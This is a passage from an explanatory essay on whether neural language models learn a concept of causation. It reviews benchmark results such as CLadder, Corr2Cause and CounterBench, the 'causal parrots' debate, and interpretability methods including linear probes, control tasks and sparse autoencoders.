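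These gains are modest, but they are evidence that predicting text can lead a network to represent hidden variables. But the gains depend on a suitable comparison. When Jin and Rinard switched only "turn left" and "turn right", the difference was indistinguishable from noise, because the robot's path was usually a mirror image of the original.

In *Passive Learning of Active Causal Strategies in Agents and Language Models* (2023), Lampinen and colleagues trained agents to imitate recordings of an expert that first experimented on a system to find causal links and then used them to reach a goal. The agents could not experiment during training, but when they could in the test, they discovered and used causal links that had never appeared in the recordings. This comes closer to a general concept of causation than a causal model of one domain does, because someone who knows how to experiment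 can deal with an unfamiliar system. But the recordings demonstrated the strategy of experimenting first, much as Butkus and Kriegeskorte's inference strings demonstrated counterfactual reasoning.

In *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training* (2024), Vashishtha and colleagues trained a transformer with 67 million weights directly on the rules of causal reasoning. One rule was transitivity, meaning that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. The transformer learned this from short chains of causes and then answered correctly for longer and branching ones.

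To do this, a network only has to follow arrows already given in the text. The same skill would work for "is an ancestor of", so it isn't specific to causation, and it doesn't help to find out which arrows are true. Following arrows can also give the wrong answer. In Butkus and Kriegeskorte's notation, let V₂ = V₁ + U₂ and V₃ = V₂ − V₁ + U₃. Then V₁ affects V₂ and V₂ affects V₃, but setting V₁ from outside doesn't change V₃, because V₁'s direct effect on V₃ cancels its effect through V₂.

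### What the training made necessary

Butkus and Kriegeskorte's network could not reach a low penalty without the coefficients, because the answers in the inference strings depend on them. Vafa and colleagues' network never had to predict a token that required knowing a force. This difference explains much of why one network learned a causal model and the other did not.

The two experiments also used tests of unequal difficulty. Butkus and Kriegeskorte tested their network on the kind of answer it had learned to give, while Vafa and colleagues tested theirs on a new kind of quantity. The Vafa network would count as a success if it were judged only on orbits. A fair comparison would require fine-tuning Butkus and Kriegeskorte's network on a new function of its coefficients and checking whether the network used those coefficients.

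Researchers can make causal knowledge necessary for success in training by having a network predict the results of interventions and giving it the correct answers. *Do-PFN* (2025) describes a transformer trained on many invented causal models. For each causal model, the transformer receives observations and has to predict the result of an intervention. After training, it can estimate the effects of interventions in a new dataset from observations alone, which may seem to contradict the causal hierarchy theorem.

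The earlier table for X and Y shows why it doesn't. If X causes Y, P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 0.8, and if Y causes X, it is 0.5. Suppose X causes Y in half of the invented models that produce this table, and Y causes X in the other half. The network then minimizes its average penalty by outputting 0.65, which is wrong in both cases. If X causes Y in all of them, the network will output 0.8, which is wrong for any real dataset in which Y causes X. In *Demystifying amortized causal discovery with transformers*, Montagna, Cairney-Leeming and colleagues (2025) make the general point about a similar network that the choice of training data acts as a prior, so it takes the place of the assumptions that older methods state openly.

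Data recorded over time can also supply some of the missing information, because later events don't cause earlier ones. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* proves that, under standard identifiability conditions, one can recover the causal links from how strongly a transformer's forecast responds to each past value. Math and Lienhart, in *Your Autoregressive Model Already Knows the Causal Graph*, extract causal links from next-token models of event sequences, such as those from vehicle diagnostics. Identifiability conditions usually require that there be no hidden common causes, as air pressure would be if the data included only barometer readings and storms.

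Arpit (2026), in *CausalNTP*, reports that transformers trained in the usual way did not learn to base their predictions only on the earlier tokens that were causally relevant, whatever order the tokens came in. He argues that neither more data nor a larger network would fix this, and proposes a different training method that generalised better to data unlike the training data. He tested the method mainly in an artificial world, with a small trial on questions in ordinary language. Nobody has measured how often a large language model's training text contains a word that only the right causal model would predict.

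## How reliable a learned concept of causation is

Kant held that a mind applies the category of cause to everything it experiences. A trained network has no such rule and learns about causes only where doing so lowers the loss on its training passages. Nothing guarantees that the weights it uses to handle causation in one kind of passage will also work in another.

### What to expect of a concept that comes from training

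The gaps will probably be in subjects that rarely appear in the training text, because correcting a mistake there barely lowers the average penalty. In the earlier example, a network that had the direction of causation wrong received an extra penalty of about 0.19 on each sentence reporting an experiment. If such sentences about some obscure subject make up one in 100,000 of the training text, correcting the mistake lowers the average penalty by about 0.000002. For a subject a thousand times as common, the reduction is about 0.002. Training therefore puts much more pressure on the network to get smoking and cancer right than the diseases of a rare orchid. Gaps aren't inevitable, since a general concept would help with every subject at once, but a network can also lower the penalty one subject at a time.

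Familiar associations should also be hard to override. Ding and Zhang's prompt, for example, describes a world where smoking prevents lung cancer. The training text contains a huge number of passages in which smoking causes lung cancer and very few with a stipulation like this one. Weights that favour the familiar continuation will be right nearly every time, so a network may fall back on it even when the prompt rules it out.

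Reliability should also depend on wording. "A causes B" and "B is an effect of A" mean the same thing, but a network starts with no connection between the two sentences. It learns to connect them only to the extent that doing so reduces its error on the training text.

Finally, the network's output may not show that anything has gone wrong. On passages like those in training, the penalty pushes the network's probabilities towards the true frequencies, so they can be a good guide to how often it is right. They may be less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of passages, where the penalty never corrected them. The network outputs a probability for every token whether or not it used anything it learned about causes.

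All of this is what one would expect, but it has not been proved. Richens and Everitt's result adds only that an agent without the right causal model must do badly under some changes to its environment.

### The causal parrots thesis

In *Causal Parrots*, Matej Zečević, Moritz Willig and colleagues argue that language models "cannot be causal" and that they recite causal knowledge people have already put into words.

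Their argument starts from what they call a loophole in the causal hierarchy theorem, which is that text can contain the causal assumptions that other observations lack. One of their examples is a reported correlation of 0.79 between countries' chocolate consumption per head and their number of Nobel laureates per head. A network trained on the national figures couldn't infer that chocolate doesn't produce laureates. A language model could get this right if its training text included articles attributing the correlation to national wealth.

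Zečević and colleagues describe this with a "meta" structural causal model, whose variables are facts about causes, such as the fact that altitude affects temperature. A language model that learns such facts from text will learn false statements in the same way, which would explain why language models get some causal questions right and others wrong.

They offer this explanation as a conjecture. They argue in part that learning from physical measurements amounts to understanding, whereas reading the result in an article does not. That standard is too strict, since most people learned from others that smoking causes cancer. It is also hard to reconcile with their own statement that a model is causal with respect to a question if it has the right fact, wherever the fact came from.

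The useful part of the thesis is its prediction that a network that only parrots its training text should fail when that text doesn't contain the answer. Butkus and Kriegeskorte's small network passed such a test, so the thesis can't be true of every network trained on text. To test large language models this way, researchers need questions whose answers can't be in the training text.

### Ordinary, unlikely and meaningless causes

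CLadder, a set of 10,112 yes-or-no questions from 2023, is one attempt at this. According to *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), each question starts from a causal graph in which every variable has two possible values. A program computes the right answer from the graph, and a template turns the problem into English. The questions cover all three of Pearl's levels.

*CRAwDAD* (Vamosi and Forkert, 2025) gives an example in which talent and effort both directly affect whether a student gets into an elite institution. Among admitted students, talent and effort have a correlation of −0.66, but talent doesn't affect how hard a student works. A student who got in without much talent probably worked hard, so looking only at admitted students creates a correlation between two things that don't affect each other. When asked whether talent affects effort, DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to work through problems at length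 before answering, first said yes because the correlation was large.

CLadder's questions come in three kinds:

- Commonsense questions use causal relationships from the research literature.
- Anti-commonsense questions replace one variable with something unrelated, so that, for instance, the shape of people's ears affects the tar in their lungs.
- Nonsense questions use invented words, as in "zory affects gwet".

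Ding and Zhang instead describe the second kind as questions in which the evidence contradicts common sense, like the one about smoking. Under either description, reciting familiar facts won't help, and there are no familiar facts about the nonsense words.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers that Vamosi and Forkert report. Guessing would get about half the answers right. The GPT-4 results are from the original study and use a prompt that sets out the steps of causal inference. The other two models are reasoning models from 2025 with about 32 billion weights each.

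| Model | Seeing | Doing | Imagining | Commonsense | Anti-commonsense | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 83 | 67 | 62 | 69 | 70 | 72 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | 91 | 77 | 68 | 78 | 79 | 77 |
| Qwen3 (32B) | 94 | 90 | 72 | 85 | 85 | 83 |

The last three columns are evidence against the parrot thesis. If these models had been reciting, they should have done much worse on the nonsense questions, and they didn't. The gaps in accuracy are between Pearl's levels. Qwen3 answers nearly all the questions about seeing and doing correctly, but gets more than a quarter of the questions about imagining wrong.

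The results call for caution because the newer models may have trained on CLadder, which has been public since 2023. Vamosi and Forkert also warned the models that answers might go against common sense, which may have kept them from relying on it.

Models do much worse when they can't reason before answering. Ding and Zhang made eight models answer 80 anti-commonsense questions with an immediate "Yes" or "No", and the models got between 35% and 53% right. The researchers describe this as a return to common sense, but a model that always followed common sense would have got almost every question wrong, whereas guessing would produce scores near 50%. Common sense may influence the answers, but it doesn't consistently override the evidence in the prompt.

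### Renamed variables and rephrased sentences

CLadder provides the causal graph and tests whether a model can work out what follows from it. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023) test the earlier step of inferring the graph from correlations. Their dataset, Corr2Cause, contains more than 200,000 problems about systems of two to six variables, with no hidden variables.

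A problem in this format might state that A correlates with C, B correlates with C, and A is independent of B, then ask whether A directly causes C. It does, because the only graph that fits is one in which A and B both cause C. The drop in pressure, the fault in the instrument and the barometer reading are related in this way. If A and B do correlate, but become independent once we know C, three graphs fit. A could cause C and C cause B, B could cause C and C cause A, or C could cause both. "A directly causes C" is true only in the first, so the correct response is to reject it, because a hypothesis counts as valid only if it holds in every graph that fits the correlations.

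About 85% of the hypotheses in the test set are invalid, so a model that rejects everything is right that often. Jin and colleagues therefore use the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a model accepts most of the valid hypotheses and few of the invalid ones. Random guessing scores about 20. GPT-4 scored 29, and the best of 17 models scored 33.

The researchers then trained models on the problems themselves. The best, a version of the older language model RoBERTa, scored 95 on new problems of the same form. Its score fell to 55 when they rephrased the hypotheses without changing the meaning, and to 68 when they kept the sentences but renamed the variables from A, B, C to Z, Y, X. Before the renaming, it had found every valid hypothesis that one variable was an indirect effect of another, but afterwards it found 18% of them.

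The variables' names carry no information about causes, so a model that had learned the rules of inference would have done just as well after the renaming. The researchers may have introduced a shortcut when they built the problems, because their graphs had arrows only from earlier variables to later ones. If the letters kept that order, a model could do well by learning that causes come first in the alphabet. This shortcut would fail after the renaming, which reversed the alphabet.

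Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Causality Manipulation of Large Language Models*, found a related weakness using real medical statements, such as that lactulose causes diarrhoea and methanol causes blindness. They made false versions by reversing a cause and its effect or by exchanging the effects of two causes. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, GPT-4 scored 0.71 at spotting the reversals when it also received the original passages, but only 0.37 at spotting the exchanges. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models judged a sentence by its overall meaning and lacked "a fixed processing route for causality". They inferred this from scores alone, and some of the exchanged statements could be true by accident. Still, the results are what one would expect if a network had learned many associations between causes and effects but no single way of handling them.

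Reasoning models do far better on Corr2Cause. In *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025) gave them a prompt that names a standard algorithm for finding causal graphs and lists its steps. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 66 and the full-sized DeepSeek-R1 scored 65. Some of the improvement over GPT-4 may come from the prompt, because Jin and colleagues didn't give GPT-4 the algorithm.

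When the researchers put each step in a separate prompt and passed each result to the next, o3-mini reached 84. It was perfect at finding which variables are directly linked and almost perfect at finding common effects. Most of its errors came in the last step, deciding whether a hypothesis holds in every remaining graph. *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation* (2024) reports that a model working through the steps is close to 100% accurate with two to four variables, but less accurate with five or six.

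So models are no longer limited to near-random performance on Corr2Cause. It is less clear whether they are still sensitive to names and phrasing, because Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar used only the original problems. A model that had never trained on those problems would have less opportunity to learn their surface patterns, so there is some reason to expect its performance to drop less when names and phrasing change.

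### Imagining otherwise with invented words

The hardest questions in CLadder ask what would have happened if something had been different. *CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,200 more questions of this kind, all with invented names and each involving five to nine events. The simplest kind states that X causes V1, V1 causes V2, and so on up to Y, then asks whether Y would have occurred if X had not. Harder kinds change two events at once, stack one supposition on another, add an observed fact, or include a common cause.

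Most of the models tested scored about 50%, the score expected from guessing. GPT-4o scored 53%. Several models gave the same answer to every question of a given type. When the prompt described the steps of causal inference, GPT-4o's score rose to 76%. In 86% of the errors made with this prompt, the models identified the causal links correctly but reasoned incorrectly from them.

Chen and colleagues then wrote a more detailed prompt with worked examples. It spells out each step of the calculation, from listing the causal links to checking the result. With this prompt, GPT-4o got 89% right and DeepSeek-V3 got 92%, up from 52%.

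Some of the original failure may have come from ambiguous wording. In ordinary English, "X causes V1" leaves open whether V1 might have happened without X, but the questions have definite answers only if each sentence gives the complete rule for an event. Two doctoral students who knew causal inference got 98% right, but they had practice examples and guidelines first. The worked examples in the long prompt may have taught the models to treat each sentence as a complete rule.

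An older failure suggests that results like this can go out of date quickly. In *Does Reasoning Emerge?*, González and Nori (2024) asked models whether numbers are divisible by 6, and then what would follow if a number had a different property, such as being divisible by 3. GPT-3.5-turbo was almost perfect on the direct questions but wrong more than 25% of the time on the hypothetical ones. GPT-4 made few errors on either. Chen and colleagues' main results don't include reasoning models, so their scores near 50% may not describe current systems.

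### Having the concept and failing to apply it

A network may get a causal question wrong because it lacks a suitable concept, or because it has one but did not use it. The second explanation becomes more likely if the failure disappears when researchers change only how the model works on the question. RoBERTa's sharp drop in performance after the renaming fits the first explanation better, since the problem was the same and a general rule would still have worked.

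GPT-4o improved on CounterBench when given a long prompt containing the method for answering counterfactual questions. This shows that GPT-4o could follow the method, but it is weaker evidence that GPT-4o already had the concept the method expresses.

Vamosi and Forkert's main experiment is more informative on this point. They had Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 check each other's answers to CLadder and argue when they disagreed. The checking model received no new facts, only an instruction to look for flaws. On questions about imagining, Qwen3 rose from 72% to 80% and DeepSeek-R1 from 68% to 80%. Between them, the models must already have been able to reach many of the answers they first got wrong. CLadder also requires arithmetic, so some of the corrected mistakes may not have involved causation. Ding and Zhang found that activations can hold the right answer when the output is wrong, which also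 suggests a failure to apply the concept.

Both kinds of failure are equally bad for someone who relies on a model's output, but they need different fixes. Clearer instructions or more time to reason may be enough if the model has the concept of causation but fails to apply it, while a model that lacks the concept needs further training.

### Confidence in wrong answers

Vamosi and Forkert also asked each model how confident it was. The models were generally as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, and their stated confidence never fell below 60%. They were no more cautious on anti-commonsense questions. In 577 cases, the first model gave a wrong answer with more than 90% confidence, and the debate corrected it.

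This fits the expectation that there is no warning when a network's grasp of causes fails, but the prompt had told the models to be confident. Their confidence did fall at the higher levels of Pearl's scheme, so it was some guide to which questions were hard, though it helps little in judging an individual answer. The debate was a better warning, because the models disagreed about roughly a quarter of the questions about imagining and only 7% of those about seeing.

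Repeating a task can also reveal unreliable answers. *CausalDS* (2026) tests AI systems on causal problems in data analysis. Two of its scores appear to give the share of tasks that a system passed at least once in three attempts and the share it passed all three times. These are 100% and 94% for GPT-6, but 88% and 68% for a Gemini model. If so, the Gemini model passed about a fifth of the tasks on some attempts but not others. The order of the systems also varies between the paper's rankings. GPT-6 came first in one with a pass rate of 96%, ahead of three systems that passed between 73% and 79%, but in another GLM 5.3 came first and GPT-6 Astra came fourth.

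### How people compare

Three trained graduate students who answered 100 CLadder questions scored 95%, higher than either 2025 model even after the debate. The doctoral students who took CounterBench needed four hours for 200 questions. These scores show what experts can do when they take their time, but are weak evidence of how people usually reason about causes.

People often reason badly about causes. Someone who takes a remedy for a cold and recovers within the week may well credit the remedy, although most colds clear up without one. People also accept a weak argument more readily when they already believe its conclusion, which is the same kind of mistake as answering from common sense when the evidence points the other way. Jin and colleagues say they built Corr2Cause partly because of everyday errors like these, and they believe that false causal inferences are common.

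A built-in way of perceiving causes wouldn't prevent these mistakes, and it adds some of its own. For example, adults see a push in the film of the two bricks, and they can't unlearn this illusion. But it depends on a few conditions, such as no pause after the contact, so someone who knows these conditions can predict when it will occur and discount it.

A network's mistakes are easier to change but harder to predict. Training on Corr2Cause turned poor models into nearly perfect ones on problems of the same form, whereas explaining the film does not correct the mistake people make about it. But the improvement only partly carried over to the same problems with the variables' letters reversed. The developers could not have learned this from the score of 95, so they had to rename the variables and test the model again.

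## Reading a concept from a network's activations

Researchers might have found RoBERTa's weakness sooner by looking at its activations. But activations vary with everything in the input, so a pattern that correlates with causal sentences may have nothing to do with causation. Before looking for the concept in activations, researchers have to decide what would count as finding it.

### What counts as representing something

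Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* sets out three criteria for representing a property, using an imagined language model that judges whether sentences are grammatical. For the model to represent which words are nouns and which are verbs, its activations must carry information about this, the model must use that information in judging sentences, and it must be possible for the activations to get a word wrong. For example, the model might wrongly judge "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical because its activations represented "waltzes" as a verb.

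On Harding's statistical notion of information, activations carry information about a property if knowing them reduces uncertainty about it across many inputs, so they can still be wrong about one input. A network could represent the direction of causation correctly for most pairs of events and still represent the barometer as a cause of the storm. The philosopher Fred Dretske's notion of information rules out such mistakes. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that, on his view, a state can't carry the information that there is a fire unless there is one.

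Yetman's *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts Harding's criterion about information but rejects two other parts of the account. Harding defines representation relative to one task, but a representation such as a map of Toronto helps a driver travel between any two points in the city. Yetman therefore asks whether the information supports reliable behaviour in general, and whether it is part of the mechanism that produces that behaviour. He also drops the criterion about mistakes, because errors in a map don't by themselves explain failure. A driver who stays on the highways is unaffected if the map has all the smaller streets wrong. The disagreement about tasks matters for causation because a network that used the direction of causation only to answer exam-style questions would meet Harding's criteria for that task but could still lack the general concept.

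Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask when a language model has something like a belief. They look for an internal mark that separates sentences the model treats as true from those it treats as false, and set four standards for it:

- Accuracy: the mark is mostly right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs.
- Coherence: it gives matching verdicts on "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", and it also works for combinations of sentences.
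- Uniformity: the same way of reading it works for cities, numbers and every other subject.
- Use: the model's output depends on it in the way one would expect of a belief.

Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a probe's accuracy isn't enough on its own to show that it has found a concept. Their main evidence comes from probes that Azaria and Mitchell had trained to separate true sentences from false ones, using no sentences that contained a negation. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Some training on other negated sentences didn't fix this. The probes had found something that correlated with truth in the original sentences but not in the negated ones.

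Uniformity is the standard that comes closest to requiring a general concept of causation. A network that stored the direction of causation one way for diseases and another way for the weather would fail it, even if it was right about both. Herrmann and Levinstein treat this standard as partly practical, because people can't easily find a representation whose form changes from subject to subject.

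Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, sets a different standard, which she takes from the philosopher Martin Davies. He described tacit knowledge as something between a rule stored explicitly in a database and behaviour that merely fits a rule. A network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs may fit the rule that cats have pointed ears and also the rule that cats have slit pupils. Its answers alone don't show whether either rule guides it. Davies requires three things before crediting a system with tacit knowledge of a rule:

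- Semantic description: its inputs and outputs mean something.
- Causal systematicity: inputs with a shared meaning go through a shared mechanism. One mechanism would handle every question about where the Eiffel Tower is, whereas a network that had memorised its answers would have a separate one for each question.
- Syntactic structure: those inputs also share some physical property that sets off the mechanism.

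Davies thought neural networks failed the last condition, because the pattern of activity for "coffee" differs between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that inputs with similar meanings only need representations that lie close together. She bases her case for a shared mechanism on an experiment by Meng and colleagues (2022), who changed a model's weights so that it answered that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome. The change mostly carried over to reworded questions and left most answers about other things unaffected. Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Hase and colleagues (2023) later found that changes elsewhere in the network worked about as well, so the experiment may not have located the mechanism.

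Closeness is a doubtful substitute for shared meaning, though. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (Diera and Scherp, 2026) explains that "happy" and "sad" occur in much the same contexts, so a network represents them very similarly even though they are opposites. "Causes" and "prevents" probably have the same problem. The Eiffel Tower experiment is also limited to a single stored fact, whereas tacit knowledge of causation in general would require a shared mechanism that handles medicines, storms and billiard balls.

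Budding, like Davies, doesn't require that people can put the mechanism's meaning into words, so a network could have tacit knowledge of causes by her standard even if no one could read it from the activations. Herrmann and Levinstein would not call such a mechanism a belief, because nobody could use it to find out what the network treats as true. Budding leaves open whether tacit knowledge is knowledge in any stronger sense. A speaker can follow a grammatical rule without having the concepts needed to state it, and a network might handle causes systematically without having the concept of a cause.

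### How a linear probe works

Probes test only for information. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a network's activations show which of two events in a sentence is the cause. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a layer and a token, such as layer 12 and the last token, by which point the network has processed the whole sentence.
2. Run 2,000 sentences through the network and record the activations h at that place. Label each sentence y = 1 if the event it names first is the cause, and y = 0 if the second is.
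3. Fit a logistic regression to 1,600 of these examples.
4. Test it on the other 400.

The logistic regression multiplies each activation by a weight of its own, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)).

The probe gives a probability of 0.88 that the first event is the cause when w·h + b is 2, 0.5 when it is 0, and 0.12 when it is −2. Fitting adjusts w and b to minimize the average of −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)], while the network's own weights stay fixed. The probe is "linear" because it only takes a weighted sum of the activations, so fitting searches for a single direction in them that separates the two kinds of sentence.

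Harding explains how a good result establishes information. The information that activations h carry about a property Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z beforehand and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once h is known. The probe's expected penalty on new examples can't be lower than the remaining uncertainty. If half the sentences have each label, H(Z) is ln 2, or about 0.69. An average penalty of 0.20 would therefore mean that the activations carry at least 0.49 of the 0.69.

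The probe's result depends heavily on the sentences used to train and test it. If "smoking" appears in both sets, the probe may learn only that smoking is usually a cause. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) addresses this kind of problem by measuring what activations add to a baseline, such as the identity of the word. In the causal example, the baseline could be the names of the two events. If a classifier can pick the cause 85% of the time from the names alone, a probe that is right 87% of the time has found very little beyond what the names provide.

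### Whether the probe did the work

A flexible enough probe can learn almost any labelling, including one that has nothing to do with the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Suppose the real task is to tell nouns from verbs. In the control task, each word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so "dog" might always be a 1 and "run" always a 0. Because the labels are random, the probe has to memorise them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

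Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 92% | 60% | 32 points |
| Small neural network | 94% | 88% | 6 points |

The second probe is slightly more accurate, but it would have done nearly as well with arbitrary labels, so we can learn little about the activations from its 94% accuracy. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for parts of speech were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy.

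Control tasks also have problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task always gives "love" the same label, although the word is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. Memorisation is therefore the best method for the control task, which makes it a poor match for the real one. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a method that scored 74% on random labels, only about 20 points below its score on real parts of speech. It was the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activations can't help with random labels. Activations can help because they usually show which word the network is processing, which is enough to look up the word's label.

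A control designed around a particular shortcut is often better. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether an activation from a given point in a model's written reasoning will let the model recover the right answer. Activations from earlier points succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early the point is. The control shuffles the labels only among activations from the same point. The real probes beat these control probes by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

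A probe for causal direction could use the same kind of control. The researcher would shuffle labels only among sentences with the same connecting phrase, such as "led to" or "was caused by". If every "was caused by" sentence names the effect first, shuffling labels within that group changes nothing. The control probe does as well as the real one, so the real probe may only be detecting the phrase.

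### What a probe's success or failure leaves open

Even a highly selective probe doesn't show that the network uses what the probe reads. For example, a very small network could forecast storms from two activations. The first is 1 if the pressure has dropped and 0 if it hasn't, and the second is 1 if the barometer reads low and 0 if it doesn't. The output layer multiplies the first by 4.4 and the second by 0, then subtracts 2.2, which gives a storm a probability of 0.9 after a drop and 0.1 otherwise. A probe can read the barometer perfectly from the second activation, even though that activation has no effect on the forecast.

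Larger networks probably contain many cases like this. Harding notes that activations preserve most of what is in the input, so a sufficiently flexible probe can recover nearly any property of a sentence, whether or not the later layers use it. To find out whether the later layers use a property, researchers have to change the activations and check whether the output changes.

A probe's failure doesn't prove that the network lacks the concept, either. Suppose two activations are each 1 or −1, all four combinations are equally common, and the property is whether the two match. Multiplying them gives the right answer every time, but a linear probe can only take a weighted sum, and the best-fitting one gives a probability of 0.5 in every case. The researcher may also have picked the wrong layer or token, or used too few examples. Butkus and Kriegeskorte's linear probes recovered only some of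 the coefficients from a network whose almost perfect answers depended on all of them.

When a linear probe does poorly, a non-linear probe can help test whether the information is there in a form the linear probe can't read. *Refit the Probe* (2026) studies small networks trained on artificial problems such as tracking nested brackets. In some of these networks the linear probe did poorly, and a probe with an extra layer did no better. In one case it scored 0.525, compared with 0.560 for the linear probe. That makes this explanation less likely, although one extra layer doesn't cover every possible form.

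### Sparse autoencoders

A researcher has to name a concept before training a probe to detect it. A sparse autoencoder instead finds recurring patterns in the activations without labels, and people work out afterwards what the patterns mean. Researchers use sparse autoencoders because a single activation often responds to several unrelated things. This happens because a layer can store more features than it has activations.

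A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations h as a much longer list of features f and then rebuilds h from them:

f = max(0, W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

Here ĥ is the rebuilt version. Each column of W₂ is the pattern of activations that one feature adds. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

The first term is the error in rebuilding h, and the second is the sparsity penalty, which adds to the loss for every active feature. If λ is 0.1, a feature with a value of 3 adds 0.3, so using it lowers the loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than 0.3. As a result, most features are zero for any given input. Researchers usually also fix the length of each column of W₂, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by shrinking the features and lengthening the columns. Some newer versions replace the penalty with a fixed number of active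 features.

People or language models label a feature by looking at the texts in which it is most active. If those texts are all about causes, they might label the feature "causation", but it could be responding to the word "because", to scientific writing or to discussions of causality as a subject. A feature for causation should be active on "the frost killed the crop", which doesn't contain "because", and inactive when "because" introduces evidence, as in "he must be home, because the lights are on". Even then, a feature that only marks the presence of a causal claim doesn't show which event is the cause. It would be equally active for "the drop in pressure caused the low reading" and "the low reading caused the drop in pressure". To represent the direction, the network would need something more, such as a feature on each event's token that marks it as cause or effect.

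Failing to find such a feature wouldn't show that the network lacks the concept either. The autoencoder is trained to reduce its own penalty, so it may split a general concept into several narrow features or leave out a rare concept.

Two papers from 2025 give further reason for caution. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, by Kantamneni and colleagues, compared probes that read autoencoder features with ordinary probes on 113 datasets. The autoencoder features gave no consistent advantage, even in cases with few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels or distribution shift, where features that matched the network's own concepts should have helped most. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, by Heap and colleagues, found that autoencoders trained on networks with random weights produced features about as easy to interpret, by the usual automated scores, as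 those from trained networks. An untrained network still passes on which words are in its input, so an autoencoder can find a feature for "because" in it. A feature that is easy to label is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned a concept.

### Looking for a relation instead of a topic

Causation is a relation between events, so a probe that detects sentences about causes hasn't found that relation. Diera and Scherp faced the same problem with relations between words. They took 1,000 word pairs for each of four relations from WordNet, a database of English word meanings. The second word in a pair could be a synonym of the first, its opposite, a more general term (dog, animal) or a more specific one (dog, beagle). They added 1,000 unrelated pairs and put every pair into three neutral sentences, such as "Consider A and B together".

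At each layer, a linear probe was trained to choose among the five kinds of pair, using the activations averaged over all the tokens. The training and test pairs had no words in common, so memorising words wouldn't help. The table shows the probes' accuracy at the best layer. Guessing would be right about a fifth of the time.

| Second word is | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
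| a synonym | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| an opposite | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| more general | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| more specific | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| unrelated | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.93 |

The pairs covered a wide range of subjects, so topic alone can't explain these results. Overall similarity can't explain them either, because Diera and Scherp found that in the middle layers, the activations for opposites were about as similar to each other as those for synonyms, yet the probes could tell opposites from synonyms.

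Diera and Scherp then reversed the two words in each sentence. When one word is more general than the other, this swaps the correct answer between "more general" and "more specific". On a test with just these two relations and unrelated pairs, Llama's accuracy fell from 0.88 to 0.81 on pairs that originally had the more general term second, and from 0.89 to 0.65 on pairs that originally had the more specific term second. They conclude that the models represent the direction of a relation unevenly.

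The results are still good evidence that the activations contain some information about direction. A probe that ignored word order would give the same answer to both versions of a pair and be wrong about at least one, so its two accuracies could add up to no more than 1. On Llama, the measured accuracies add up to 1.69 and 1.54. These totals are far above the limit, though the limit isn't exact here because the best layer sometimes differed between the two versions. Averaging over tokens also loses some information about word order, which may account for some of the drop. A probe for causation needs the same test, since a network that stored only "these two events are causally related" would fail it.

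The probes were also sensitive to wording. On a sentence form not used in their training, their average accuracy across Llama's layers fell from 0.72 to 0.47, although the best layer still reached 0.92. Diera and Scherp take the 0.92 as a sign that the information survives the change in wording. But they chose the best of 32 layers using the test results, and a layer chosen beforehand might do much worse.

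They then used sparse autoencoders with 32,768 features to find which features the probes relied on. For each relation in Llama, they picked the 256 features with the largest weights in the probe. Adding these features to unrelated pairs raised the share of those pairs that the probe assigned to the relation by 66 to 79 percentage points. Adding random sets of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect. So the relation was spread over many features, with no single feature for "opposite".

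Changing a probe's most heavily weighted features can be expected to change its answer, but the effect was not automatic. In GPT-2, the same procedure moved the answer by at most 9 points. Diera and Scherp measured these changes only at the probe and left to later work the question of whether the model's own output would change too.

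## Testing whether the network uses the concept

Editing activations can show whether a network uses the information that a probe detects. In the small storm-forecasting network from the discussion of probes, p is the activation for a drop in pressure and b is the activation for a low barometer reading. Each is either 1 or 0, and only p affects the forecast.

### Erasing and steering

The simplest activation edit removes a property. If w is the direction a probe has found, scaled to length 1, the researcher replaces the activations h with

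h − (w·h)w,

which leaves nothing along w and doesn't touch anything at right angles to it. In the storm network, erasing b changes nothing. Erasing p fixes the probability of a storm at 0.1 on every day, so the network needs p for its forecasts.

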